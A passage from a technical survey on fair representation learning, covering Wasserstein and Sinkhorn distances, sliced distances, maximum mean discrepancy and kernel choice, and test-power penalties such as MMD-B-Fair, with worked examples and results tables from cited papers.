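W(P₀, P₁) = sup over v with slope at most 1 of | E₀[v(Z)] − E₁[v(Z)] |

Half of the equivalence is easy to prove. For any plan and any such v, the difference between the averages equals E_γ[v(Z₀) − v(Z₁)], which is at most E_γ‖Z₀ − Z₁‖. So every discriminator's score is at most every plan's transport cost. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the highest score equals the lowest transport cost.

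In the example, v(z) = z averages 10/3 for women and 5 for men. The difference is 5/3, so no plan can move one group onto the other with a smaller average distance. If the last man had 5 instead of 10, the averages would be equal and v(z) = z would give a difference of zero, although sorting gives a distance of 2/3. The best discriminator must then bend in the middle, as v(z) = −|z − 3.5| does.

### An encoder that shrinks its output

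Multiplying all six values by 0.1 reduces the Wasserstein distance from 5/3 to 1/6, but a head can still distinguish exactly the same people as before. If the two samples are treated as distributions, their Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at 0.462 and their KL divergence stays infinite, because scaling moves the points without changing their probabilities.

Bellemare and colleagues count this scale sensitivity as an advantage, since a loss for predictions should reward a model that is nearly right. For a fair encoder it is a problem, because the encoder can lower the fairness penalty by shrinking its output, and a steeper head can undo the shrinking. If the encoder multiplies its output by 0.01, the penalty falls to 1% of its value and the task loss need not change. Repeated shrinking can bring the objective arbitrarily close to the task loss of an unconstrained model, whatever the fairness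 weight λ. Unless something fixes the scale, λ affects how fast the encoder shrinks its output but doesn't determine a trade-off between fairness and task loss.

Normalising every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 helps but does not fully solve the problem. Let U be an attribute with standard deviation 1 that is unrelated to the group, and let the encoder output (U, U + 0.001·S). Both coordinates have a standard deviation of about 1, and the distance between the groups is 0.001. A head can recover S perfectly by subtracting the first coordinate from the second and multiplying by 1,000. Removing the correlation between coordinates would reveal this encoding, but an encoder could still store the group elsewhere, for example in the third decimal place of a rounded number.

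One can limit the head instead. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) trains representations with Wasserstein distance and clips the weights of both the adversary and the predictor, so that shrinking the representation costs accuracy. This works during training, but a vendor's later head need not obey the limit. (The section on experiments reports how much encoders shrink in practice under one version of the distance.)

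### A network as the discriminator

With many coordinates, the most common approach is to train a neural network as the discriminator v. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, set out the standard algorithm for image generators. For a fair encoder it becomes:

1. Draw a batch of women and a batch of men, encode them, and compute the difference between the network's averages.
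2. Pick random points on the lines that connect women with men, measure the network's slope at each, and subtract a multiple of the average of (slope − 1)². This is the gradient penalty. The usual multiple is 10.
3. Update the network to increase the result. Repeat from step 1, typically no more than ten times.
4. Draw new batches, hold the network fixed, and update the encoder and the head to lower the task loss plus λ times the difference in averages.

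Arjovsky and colleagues originally used weight clipping instead of step 2. After every update, they moved any weight outside a small interval back to its nearest edge. This bounds the slope by a number K that isn't known exactly, so the network estimates K times the distance. For example, a linear discriminator on 60 coordinates with weights between −0.01 and 0.01 has a slope of at most 0.077, so its estimate is at most 8% of the distance. Changing the network's size changes K, and therefore the effective fairness weight.

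Either version needs a few extra network updates per encoder update, but a well-trained discriminator doesn't stop the encoder from learning, as a well-trained Jensen-Shannon adversary can. In the two-point example, the best discriminator has slope 1 everywhere between the groups, however far apart they are.

The weakness of estimating the distance with a neural network is that the estimate can be far too small. Stanczuk and colleagues took two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs, for which a linear program gives a distance of 41.21. They trained a discriminator with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates and divided its estimate by the steepest slope they found. Over a range of settings, the result was about a tenth of the linear program's distance. They also trained a generator on points in the plane that form eight clusters, and at the end of training the true distance was 6.92 times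 the network's estimate.

These networks had an easier task than one that trains alongside an encoder, because the two distributions in the photograph test never changed. The paper also argues that a more accurate distance produces blurrier generated faces, but that objection doesn't apply to fair encoders, which don't generate images. Underestimating the distance is still a risk for them because, as with other lower bounds, group differences may remain that the network fails to detect.

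### Sinkhorn's regularised version

One could instead solve the linear program for each batch, but the time this takes grows roughly with the cube of the batch size. The entropy-regularised version is faster because it favours plans that spread probability widely. Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, define it with squared distances:

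OT_ε(P₀, P₁) = min over γ of E_γ‖Z₀ − Z₁‖² + ε · KL(γ ‖ P₀ ⊗ P₁)

Here P₀ ⊗ P₁ is the plan that shares out each woman's probability among the men without regard to distance. Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, use Sinkhorn's matrix scaling to find the minimum:

1. For every woman i and man j, compute Eᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/ε).
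2. Give every woman a weight φᵢ = 1. Set each man's weight to ψⱼ = (1/m) / Σᵢ Eᵢⱼφᵢ, then reset each woman's to φᵢ = (1/n) / Σⱼ Eᵢⱼψⱼ. Repeat until the weights settle.
3. The plan is γᵢⱼ = φᵢEᵢⱼψⱼ. Compute its cost and update the encoder.

Each repetition takes time proportional to n · m and runs efficiently on a graphics card. With 128 people from each group, the table has 16,384 entries.

The regularised cost isn't zero for identical groups. If women and men are both split evenly between the points 0 and 1 and ε = 1, the best plan needlessly moves 27% of the probability to the other point, and OT_ε is 0.38. Oneto and colleagues therefore use the Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts each group's cost against itself:

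S_ε(P₀, P₁) = OT_ε(P₀, P₁) − ½ OT_ε(P₀, P₀) − ½ OT_ε(P₁, P₁)

The main difficulty is choosing ε. If ε is very small, the weights converge slowly and Eᵢⱼ rounds to zero. At a squared distance of 10 and ε = 0.01, Eᵢⱼ is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Working with logarithms prevents the rounding, but convergence is still slow. If ε is very large, every plan is close to P₀ ⊗ P₁, and the divergence approaches the squared distance between the two groups' means. Two Gaussian groups with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2 then have a divergence near zero, although it would be 1 without regularisation.

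Shrinking makes this worse. If the encoder divides its output by 10, squared distances fall by a factor of 100, so leaving ε unchanged has the same effect as making it 100 times larger at the original scale. The penalty falls and also becomes less sensitive to differences other than those in the means.

### One-dimensional slices

Because sorting is fast, one can also reduce the problem to one dimension many times. For each of many random directions, one projects everybody's representation onto it, sorts the women and the men separately, and averages the differences between partners of the same rank. The sliced Wasserstein distance is the average of these results over all the directions. With L directions and n people per group, the running time is proportional to L · n ln n, and there is no network to train and no ε to choose.

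A projection never lengthens a distance, so the sliced distance is at most the full one, and it is often far smaller. Suppose the groups differ only by a shift of length θ in a 60-dimensional space. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the shift, so the average projected distance is about 0.10θ. But a vendor's linear head can use the direction of the shift, along which the groups differ by the full θ. Searching for the direction with the largest projected distance would fix this, but it brings back an inner optimisation that can fail, as a discriminator's can.

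### How many people an estimate needs

Even an exact solver computes the distance between two samples, not between the distributions behind them. On average the sample distance is too large, because the best discriminator for a sample also fits its accidents. (So an exact solver tends to overestimate the distance, whereas a network tends to underestimate it.)

The size of the error depends on the dimension. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the expected distance between a sample of n points and the distribution they were drawn from, provided that extreme values are rare enough. In one dimension, the distance shrinks like n^(−1/2), the usual rate for an average. In two dimensions, the rate has an extra logarithmic factor, and in d ≥ 3 dimensions it is n^(−1/d). This rate is sharp, while Park and colleagues quote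 a looser one.

One of Fournier and Guillin's examples shows why. Probability is spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, which is divided into n small cubes with sides proportional to n^(−1/d). A sample of n points leaves about 37% of the small cubes empty on average. A fixed share of the probability in each empty cube has to travel a distance proportional to the cube's side to reach any sampled point. In high dimensions, that side shrinks very slowly as n grows.

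| Dimension d | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |
| 14 | 16,384 times |
| 20 | about 1 million times |

Weed and Bach (2017) proved in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of coordinates. If a smooth encoder without added noise maps 14 attributes to 60 coordinates, the relevant d is at most 14. Weed and Bach also showed that, as the sample grows, the error can fall much faster at first than later. For example, if the representations form a few tight clusters, a modest sample is enough to measure how the groups divide among the clusters, and the slow rate appears only at distances smaller than the width of a cluster.

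Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of samples from one 20-dimensional Gaussian, so the true distance was zero. With 10,000 points in each sample, the computed distance was still far from zero. They extrapolated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points. A better estimator wouldn't help much, since Liang (2019), in *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric*, proved that estimating the distance to a given accuracy is not significantly easier than estimating the distributions themselves to that accuracy. A faster rate requires assumptions about the distributions or a smaller class of discriminators.

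### Biased gradients from small batches

Bellemare and colleagues proved that when Wasserstein distance is estimated from small batches, the errors in its gradient don't always cancel out over many batches. If they did, training wouldn't need an accurate distance at every step. Instead, the average of the batch gradients can differ from the true gradient, and following them can lead to the wrong minimum.

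Suppose Z is 0 or 1, 1% of men have Z = 1, and the encoder determines the share θ of women with Z = 1. The true distance is |θ − 0.01|, which is zero at θ = 0.01. With a batch of 64 men, the estimated distance is |θ − r|, where r is the share of men in that batch with Z = 1. The average of this estimate is smallest when θ is the median of r, not its mean. More than half of all batches contain no man with Z = 1, so the median is 0, and training moves θ to 0, leaving no women with Z = 1.

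The error is small in this example because the median and mean of such a share differ by at most about 0.7 divided by the batch size, or 0.011 for a batch of 64. But with a batch of one, training would set θ to 0 even if 30% of men had Z = 1.

Two batches drawn from identical groups almost always differ, which is a more serious problem for encoders. If both groups are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the distance between batches of 64 women and 64 men averages about 0.23s. Gradient descent on this distance reduces s, although the groups already match. The effect is stronger in higher dimensions. Stanczuk and colleagues found that, when distances were computed in batches, a few cluster centres were closer to a data set than real images were. An encoder trained to reduce this distance may similarly erase useful differences between people, which lowers accuracy without making the representation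 any fairer.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the effect of the bias by training a network to predict the year of a song from 90 features. Minimising the batch Wasserstein distance gave clearly larger errors than minimising the Cramér distance, which is the integral of the squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions. Like the Wasserstein distance, the Cramér distance depends on how far apart values are, but its batch gradients are unbiased. Its counterpart in several dimensions is the energy distance, 2E‖Z₀ − Z₁‖ − E‖Z₀ − Z₀′‖ − E‖Z₁ − Z₁′‖, which has the same form as the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

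### Use in fair representations

*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) was an early use of Wasserstein distance between the groups' representations. It trains an encoder and a task classifier against an adversary that estimates the distance. The goal is both demographic parity and individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar predictions. Limiting the classifier's slope links the two goals, because the classifier then can't give very different predictions for neighbouring representations.

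Oneto and colleagues tested the Sinkhorn divergence with heads trained on new tasks, using gender as the sensitive attribute. Their data were exam results of 15,362 pupils at 139 London schools, with one task per school; grades of 5,000 students in ten exams at the University of Genoa; and 100,000 film ratings. They trained an encoder on all but one of the tasks and froze it, then trained a linear head on 70% of the remaining task's data and tested it on the rest. The table shows the error rate and parity gap for encoders that have a sigmoid output and don't take gender as an input. The gap is the difference between genders in the probability of each possible output, averaged over outputs.

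| Method | School | University | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 7.7%, 0.088 | 9.1%, 0.175 | 7.9%, 0.128 |
| Madras and colleagues | 12.9%, 0.023 | 12.9%, 0.160 | 11.4%, 0.018 |
| Edwards and Storkey | 13.4%, 0.032 | 11.0%, 0.101 | 11.5%, 0.022 |
| Matching the means | 9.9%, 0.018 | 11.7%, 0.136 | 10.3%, 0.012 |
| MMD | 10.1%, 0.017 | 11.9%, 0.126 | 10.1%, 0.009 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 10.2%, 0.017 | 11.6%, 0.115 | 9.8%, 0.008 |

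The paper concludes that its three penalties, in the last three rows, beat the earlier methods. That holds for the school and film data, but on the university data Edwards and Storkey's adversary had a lower error and a smaller gap than all three. Sinkhorn divergence and MMD are too close to rank, because the standard deviation of their gaps on the university data over 30 repetitions was 0.009, nearly as large as the difference between them.

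Matching only the means did almost as well, probably because every head was linear. A linear head's average score can differ between the groups only if the means of the representation differ. A test with more flexible heads would show more clearly whether the Sinkhorn divergence removes other differences between the groups. Oneto and colleagues proved that a small MMD on the training tasks carries over to new ones if there are enough tasks, but they did not prove this for the Sinkhorn divergence.

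### Barycentres

Recent work has mostly applied the distance to predictions for a known task rather than to representations. A prediction is a single number, so sorting the predictions gives the exact distance. The target also fixes the scale, because shrinking a salary prediction in dollars would make it wrong.

The Wasserstein barycentre is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the groups. The distance is W₂, the square root of the average squared move. In one dimension, the barycentre's quantiles are weighted averages of the groups' quantiles. If an unconstrained model predicts 1, 3 and 6 for three women and 2, 3 and 10 for three men, the barycentre with equal weights is 1.5, 3 and 8. Each person then gets the value at their rank within their group.

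*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) proves that applying this to the best unconstrained predictor gives the most accurate predictor under squared loss that has exact parity. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) restates that the extra squared error equals the weighted sum of squared distances from the groups to the barycentre. In the example, the predictions move by 0.5, 0 and 2 in each group, so the extra error is (0.25 + 0 + 4)/3 = 1.42. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) uses the same one-dimensional formula to study where the unfairness of a linear model comes from.

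Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, allow the groups' predictions to differ by a chosen tolerance. For two groups and squared loss, they showed that the best solution depends on the version of the distance. In the example, the differences between partners are 1, 0 and 4. With a tolerance of 1:

| Distance | What happens to the differences | Result |
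|---|---|---|
| W₁ (average move) | all shrink by the same amount, but not below zero | 0, 0, 3 |
| W₂ (root of the average squared move) | all shrink by the same factor | 0.42, 0, 1.68 |
| W∞ (largest move) | the largest are cut to the tolerance | 1, 0, 1 |

The ordinary Wasserstein distance, W₁, leaves one pair with a difference of 3, while W∞ ensures that no pair differs by more than 1. A data owner worried about large gaps at the top of the salary scale should therefore not rely on W₁ alone.

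*OT-FairBoost* (2026) adds W₂ to gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from many decision trees. Everyone in the same leaf of a tree gets the same value, so ties are common and more than one transport plan can be optimal. The method therefore combines equal predictions and weights each distinct value by the share of the group that receives it.

For whole representations, both groups would have to be moved to a barycentre in many dimensions, where sorting no longer works. Montesuma and colleagues compute the barycentre from small batches, 2 to 50 times faster than solvers that use all the data at once. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters Through Flow Matching*, Montesuma (2026) trains one network that produces the barycentre for any choice of group weights. This method ranked best on average among 15 methods on ten benchmarks, but the benchmarks test domain adaptation, so the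 results are weak evidence for fairness.

### Which individuals share a representation

Even a distance of zero does not determine which woman is sent to the same point as which man. Suppose 1, 3 and 6 are now the women's test scores, 2, 3 and 10 are the men's, and the encoder receives S. It could send both groups to the points a, b and c in order of score, or it could send the women to a, b and c and the men to c, b and a, so that the weakest woman shares a point with the strongest man. Every dissimilarity measure is zero in both cases, and every head satisfies parity. But the average squared difference in score between people who share a point is 5.7 in the first case and 32.3 in the second.

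*Fairness Through Matching* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, for every model with exact parity there is a way to match the two groups so that partners get the same prediction. Conversely, if partners' predictions differ by δ on average under any matching, the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions is at most δ, and so is the gap in average score. These bounds hold whether or not the matching is sensible.

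The proposed method chooses the matching in advance. For each batch, a linear program pairs women with men so that the average squared distance between their original attributes is as small as possible. Training then penalises the difference between the predictions for each pair. The units of the attributes therefore matter again, since measuring age in months instead of years changes who counts as similar.

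Close matches help with fairness within subsets, such as older or married people, because two similar people more often belong to the same subset. The paper bounds the gap within a subset by the sum of three terms: the model's slope times the square root of the average squared distance between partners, the total variation between the groups within the subset, which matching can't reduce, and a term proportional to δ.

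The experiments used two-layer networks with gender as the sensitive attribute. On the Dutch data set, the methods were compared at the same overall gap in average score, 0.120. The table shows their gaps in positive predictions within two subsets that none of them had used in training.

| Method | Married | Not married |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions (a constrained-training method) | 0.258 | 0.061 |
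| Penalty on the squared gap | 0.372 | 0.131 |
| Adversary on predictions | 0.237 | 0.095 |
| Matching | 0.204 | 0.068 |

Matching gave the smallest gap among married people and nearly the smallest among the rest, but a gap of 0.204 is still large. Adding the label to the matching cost, so that people with the same outcome tend to become partners, improves accuracy a little. On Adult, at a parity gap of 0.033, it raised accuracy from 80.6% to 81.0% and narrowed the gap among people with high incomes from 0.052 to 0.043. However, partners can then differ more in their other attributes.

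## Maximum mean discrepancy and the choice of kernel

When representations have many coordinates, estimating the Wasserstein distance between groups means solving an optimisation problem at every training step. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is also an integral probability metric, but its best discriminator has an exact formula and can be computed without a search. However, MMD requires a choice of kernel, which determines which differences between the groups it can detect.

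### Where the formula comes from

A kernel k comes with a map φ that turns each representation z into a vector φ(z), often with infinitely many coordinates. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(z′)⟩ equals the similarity k(z, z′). Every discriminator f in the kernel's space is itself a vector, with f(z) = ⟨f, φ(z)⟩. Gretton and colleagues derive the formula from this in four steps:

1. An average of inner products is the inner product with the average, so E₀[f(Z)] = ⟨f, μ₀⟩, where μ₀ is the average of φ(Z) in group 0. The same holds for group 1 and μ₁.
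2. The difference between the groups' averages is therefore ⟨f, μ₀ − μ₁⟩.
3. Among all f of norm at most 1, this is largest when f points in the direction of μ₀ − μ₁. Its value is then the length of that vector, so MMD = ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖.
4. Squaring and expanding gives MMD² = ⟨μ₀, μ₀⟩ + ⟨μ₁, μ₁⟩ − 2⟨μ₀, μ₁⟩, which equals E[k(Z₀, Z₀′)] + E[k(Z₁, Z₁′)] − 2 E[k(Z₀, Z₁)].

Up to a constant factor, the best discriminator at a point z is the average similarity of z to group 0 minus its average similarity to group 1.

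Park and colleagues give the last expression as the formula for MMD rather than MMD². This matters because the guarantee for later heads uses the square root of that expression.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Some kernels lack this property. The plain inner product k(z, z′) = z · z′ compares only the groups' means, and a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish groups that share a mean and a variance.

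### A worked estimate

Suppose two women have the representations 0 and 1, and two men have 1 and 2. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the similarity is 1 at distance 0, 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 2. Of the two common ways to average these similarities, the unbiased estimate compares only distinct people within a group, while the biased one also counts each person's similarity to themselves.

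| | Unbiased | Biased |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity among women | 0.6065 | 0.8033 |
| Average similarity among men | 0.6065 | 0.8033 |
| Average similarity of women to men | 0.5871 | 0.5871 |
| Squared MMD | 0.039 | 0.432 |

The estimates for the same four people differ by a factor of eleven. If a is the average similarity between distinct members of a group of n people, counting that group's self-similarities adds (1 − a)/n to the estimate. This follows from the exact relation between the two estimates in *FastMMD* (2014). For a batch of 32 women and 32 men with a = 0.5 in each group, the total excess is 0.031, which can easily be larger than the true value. With 10,000 people in each group, it is 0.0001.

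The excess also affects training. An encoder can reduce it by pulling the members of each group closer together, which raises a, even if the groups already match. Wasserstein distance has the same problem in small batches. The unbiased estimate avoids this problem because, with a fixed kernel, its gradients average out to the true gradient over many batches. But it can be negative, and then it has no real square root, which a guarantee needs. For example, if both women and men had the values 0 and 1, the estimate would be −0.39.

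The choice of estimate matters less for statistical tests, since the threshold for detecting a difference shifts with the estimate. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025) reports cases in which the biased estimate gives the better test.

### A dimension-free error rate

Gretton and colleagues proved that the error of the estimated MMD shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of people sampled from each group, whatever the dimension of the representation. The dimension doesn't affect this rate because the estimate is built from averages of similarities that always lie between 0 and 1. With 10,000 people from each group, their bound puts the error below 0.08 with 95% confidence. Halving the error takes four times as much data, whereas for Wasserstein distance in ten dimensions it can take 1,024 times as much.

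However, this doesn't make MMD equally sensitive in any number of dimensions, because its true value can shrink as coordinates are added. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, point out that people often confuse accurate estimation with the ability to detect a difference. They propose keeping the KL divergence between the distributions constant as the dimension increases, so that the problem itself gets neither easier nor harder. In one of their examples, two Gaussian groups have standard deviation 1 in every coordinate and centres 1 apart along the first coordinate only, so the other coordinates contain no information about the group.

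The table shows this example for d coordinates. The width √(2d) is roughly the typical distance between two people. The last column is the squared MMD at that width divided by the standard deviation of its unbiased estimate. That standard deviation is calculated for a batch of 64 women and 64 men, as if the two groups were identical.

| Coordinates d | Largest gap of any head | Squared MMD, width 1 | Squared MMD, width √(2d) | Signal relative to noise |
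|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.383 | 0.0013 | 0.028 | 7 |
| 60 | 0.383 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0050 | 3 |

The largest possible gap stays the same, but the difference becomes harder to detect. At width 1 and 60 coordinates, the signal is about a thousandth of the noise, so a batch contains practically no information about it. In simulations, Reddi and colleagues found that the power to detect the difference fell as the dimension increased, at every width they tried.

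They also explain that an experiment by Gretton and colleagues had suggested otherwise because it moved the second group's centre by 1 in every coordinate instead of just one, so the groups moved further apart as the dimension grew. A data owner therefore can't apply one target value of MMD to representations with different numbers of coordinates. A squared MMD of 0.005 with 60 coordinates can allow the same gap as 0.166 with one coordinate.

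### Too narrow and too wide

With a very narrow kernel, everybody is similar only to themselves, and the groups look alike because nobody resembles anybody. With a very wide kernel, everybody is similar to everybody. The Gaussian similarity is then close to 1 − ‖z − z′‖²/(2σ²), where σ is the width, and substituting this into the formula leaves

MMD² ≈ ‖mean of P₀ − mean of P₁‖² / σ²

so only a difference in means still counts. The next table compares two pairs of one-dimensional Gaussian groups. The first pair has centres 1 apart and equal spread, which allows a gap of 0.38. The second pair has equal centres but standard deviations of 1 and 2, which allows a gap of 0.32.

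| Kernel width | Squared MMD, different centres | Squared MMD, different spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.0097 | 0.0006 |

At width 10, the difference in spread counts for a sixteenth as much as the difference in centres, although the two are about equally harmful.

The width also determines whether the encoder receives a gradient. In the earlier example of two points at distance 5, a kernel of width 1 gave almost no gradient. A fixed width also lets the encoder lower MMD by shrinking its output, as it can with Wasserstein distance.

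The usual remedy is the median rule, which sets the width to the median distance between people in the pooled sample. If one recomputes the median for every batch, shrinking the output no longer changes MMD. Gretton and colleagues call the rule a heuristic compromise between the two extremes. Reddi and colleagues found that it gave the most powerful test for Gaussian groups that differ in their means. For Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, much larger widths worked better.

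The median rule fails when the groups differ at a much smaller scale than the typical distance between points. Suppose the women are spread evenly over the points 0, 100 and 200, and the men over 1, 101 and 201. The median distance is 100, and a kernel of that width gives a squared MMD of only 0.00002, although a head can tell the groups apart perfectly. A kernel of width 1 gives 0.26.

### Mixtures of widths and learned kernels

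Averaging several kernels removes the need to choose a single width. The squared MMD with the averaged kernel is the average of the squared MMDs with the individual kernels, so in the last example, averaging the kernels of widths 1 and 100 gives 0.13.

Shen and colleagues use the rational quadratic kernel, which mixes infinitely many Gaussian widths:

k(z, z′) = (1 + ‖z − z′‖² / (2αl²))^(−α)

Here l sets the typical width, and a smaller α spreads the mixture over more widths. This kernel falls off far more slowly with distance than the Gaussian kernel. For the two points at distance 5, with l = 1 and α = 2, the slope is 0.026, about 700 times that of the Gaussian of width 1.

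Another option is to learn the kernel. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) passes the data through a neural network, applies a Gaussian kernel to the output, and trains both to detect the difference between two samples as reliably as possible. A learned kernel can find differences that a standard kernel misses. But training a fair encoder with one again requires the inner search that the closed formula had removed, and that search may fail.

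Recent work on representations often uses a simple kernel. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* trains an autoencoder with an MMD penalty of weight 10, a fixed kernel parameter of 1 and batches of 64. *FnRGNN* (2025) applies a penalty with a Gaussian kernel to the embeddings of a graph neural network, which makes predictions about connected people or items. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) tried Gaussian and Laplace kernels on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The MMD values were small for every version, even without fine-tuning, and tuning the fairness weight gave values of 200 and 500. Weights like these are hard to interpret without knowing the kernel and the scale of the data.

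### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

The Variational Fair Autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues was the first well-known fair encoder with an MMD penalty. Its decoder receives the sensitive attribute S as an input, so the representation Z doesn't have to encode it. The model also assumes that Z and S are independent, but nothing forces the encoder to satisfy this assumption, and information about S can still leak into Z if the label correlates with S. Louizos and colleagues added the penalty for this reason. With more than two groups, they compare each group with the whole population.

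They used the biased estimate and approximated it with random features:

1. Draw D random directions w and D random offsets b. They used D = 500.
2. Replace each person's representation by the D numbers √(2/D) · cos(w · z + b). The inner product of two such vectors is approximately the Gaussian similarity of the two people.
3. Average these vectors within each group. The squared distance between the two averages approximates the squared MMD.

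The computation needed for the approximation grows linearly with the number of people rather than quadratically. Louizos and colleagues describe it as typically much faster, but that is doubtful for small batches. A batch of 128 people has 16,384 pairs, while computing 500 features for each person requires 64,000 cosines.

The penalty doesn't guarantee that S is hard to recover, as the adversary of Moyer and colleagues showed on the Adult data.

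### Training against the power of a test

*MMD-B-Fair* (Deka and Sutherland, 2023) penalises the power of a two-sample test instead of MMD itself. The test computes MMD from a sample of each group and reports a difference if the result exceeds a threshold, which is set to keep the rate of false alarms at a chosen level α, such as 5%. The power is the probability that the test detects a real difference. If even a good test has a power of only 5% at that α, it reports a difference no more often than it would for identical groups.

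The aim is a representation on which a test can't distinguish women from men but can distinguish people with high incomes from people with low incomes. The test's power measures both goals on the same scale, from 0 to 1. If the objective used MMD divided by its standard deviation instead, the encoder could keep improving it by separating the income groups further, without making the representations of women and men any more alike.

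For a test on m people from each group, the power is approximately

Φ( (MMD² − c/m) / √V )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, c/m is the threshold and V is the variance of the estimate. Earlier work, which wanted powerful tests, simply maximised MMD²/√V. Ignoring the threshold does little harm there, because it becomes unimportant in large samples. When minimising power one can't ignore it. MMD² is never negative, so without the threshold the formula never gives a value below 0.5.

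The standard way to find the threshold is to shuffle the group labels many times and recompute MMD after each shuffle. Deka and Sutherland tried this, but it needed perhaps a hundred times as many matrix-vector multiplications. The estimated threshold also depended strongly on the MMD estimate when both were computed from the same people, so training rarely pushed the estimated power below about 0.5. Using separate people for the two estimates helped but halved the effective batch size.

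Their solution relies on a block test, which splits the data into b blocks of B people per group, computes the unbiased estimate in each block and averages the results. An average of many independent estimates is approximately normal, so the threshold is known in advance. For α = 5% it is 1.645 standard deviations. The power becomes

Φ( √b · MMD² / √V_B − 1.645 )

where V_B is the variance within one block. This is 5% when MMD is zero, 50% when the first term is 1.645 and 95% when it is 3.29. It contains only MMD² and its variance, both of which one can estimate from a single batch. Deka and Sutherland therefore never split the training data. They insert their estimates into the formula for a hypothetical block test.

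Each training step computes the power for a grid of Gaussian kernels with different widths and uses the highest value. This stops the encoder from leaving gender differences at a scale that one kernel would miss. The objective is the power for gender minus the power for the target, plus an ordinary classification loss. One version compares all women with all men, and the other compares women and men who have the same label, which corresponds to equalised odds (equal prediction rates among people with the same true outcome).

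One weakness of the formula is that power levels off near 1, so the gradient almost vanishes when the groups start far apart and the first term is large. A similar problem occurs with an adversary that is too good.

### Results of MMD-B-Fair

On Adult, the equalised-odds version traded off accuracy and fairness better than the four methods it was compared with. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records, both versions tied with the method of Kim and colleagues, which uses sigmoid discriminators. On health-insurance records, that method did better at low accuracy and about equally well at higher accuracy.

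Deka and Sutherland then froze the encoders trained on the health records and trained classifiers, with no fairness penalty, to predict five medical conditions that the encoders had not been trained on. The sensitive attribute was age at first claim, in two groups. The table shows their results averaged over the five conditions.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.477 |
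| *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* | 66.0% | 0.349 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 60.1% | 0.015 |
| Kim and colleagues | 71.5% | 0.287 |
| MMD-B-Fair, parity version | 69.9% | 0.210 |
| MMD-B-Fair, equalised-odds version | 69.5% | 0.110 |

The equalised-odds version is a reasonable compromise between an accurate but unfair method and a fair but inaccurate one. The first two rows are somewhat suspect, because each of those methods has exactly the same gap in all five conditions even though its accuracy varies.

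Perhaps surprisingly, the equalised-odds version also has the smaller parity gap. Deka and Sutherland note that the parity version performs poorly when the target and the sensitive attribute are strongly correlated. Revealing the target then conflicts with hiding the sensitive attribute. Comparing people with the same label removes most of that conflict.

They also checked how much information about gender remained in the Adult representations. A two-sample test with a learned kernel, applied to 64 people at a time, detected a difference between the genders in the parity version at every fairness weight, even though a new two-layer classifier's accuracy of only 50% suggested that no information was left. The genders were much harder to distinguish in the equalised-odds version. A test can succeed where a classifier fails because it pools weak evidence from many people, while a classifier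 judges each person separately.

Replacing power with the ratio MMD²/√V made the representation perfectly fair but useless for predicting income. This is probably because power can't exceed 1, which limits the penalty, while the ratio is unbounded and can overwhelm the classification loss.

### MMD as a stand-in for total variation

A data owner ultimately wants a small total variation, since that is the largest gap between groups that any head can produce. Shen and colleagues minimise MMD instead, because total variation has no gradient when the groups don't overlap and is hard to estimate from a sample. MMD has neither problem, and with a suitable kernel both measures are zero exactly when the groups have the same distribution.

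That argument applies only when MMD is exactly zero. For kernels with similarities of at most 1, MMD is at most twice the total variation, so a large MMD means that some head has a large gap. But a small MMD doesn't guarantee a small total variation. In the earlier example with groups at 0.499 and 0.501, moving the groups closer together makes MMD arbitrarily small, while total variation stays at 1.

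Experiments by Shen and colleagues show how much this matters. They trained encoders without task labels and adjusted the fairness weight to bring the unbiased estimate of squared MMD to zero. They then trained new attackers to predict the sensitive attribute. The last column gives the gap of a head that copies the best attacker. This gap equals twice the attacker's balanced accuracy minus 1.

| Data | Attribute | Balanced accuracy without penalty | Balanced accuracy with MMD | Gap still possible |
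|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of objects | colour | 93.5% | 50.7% | 0.01 |
| Adult | gender | 84.6% | 57.3% | 0.15 |
| Faces | gender | 97.3% | 75.7% | 0.51 |

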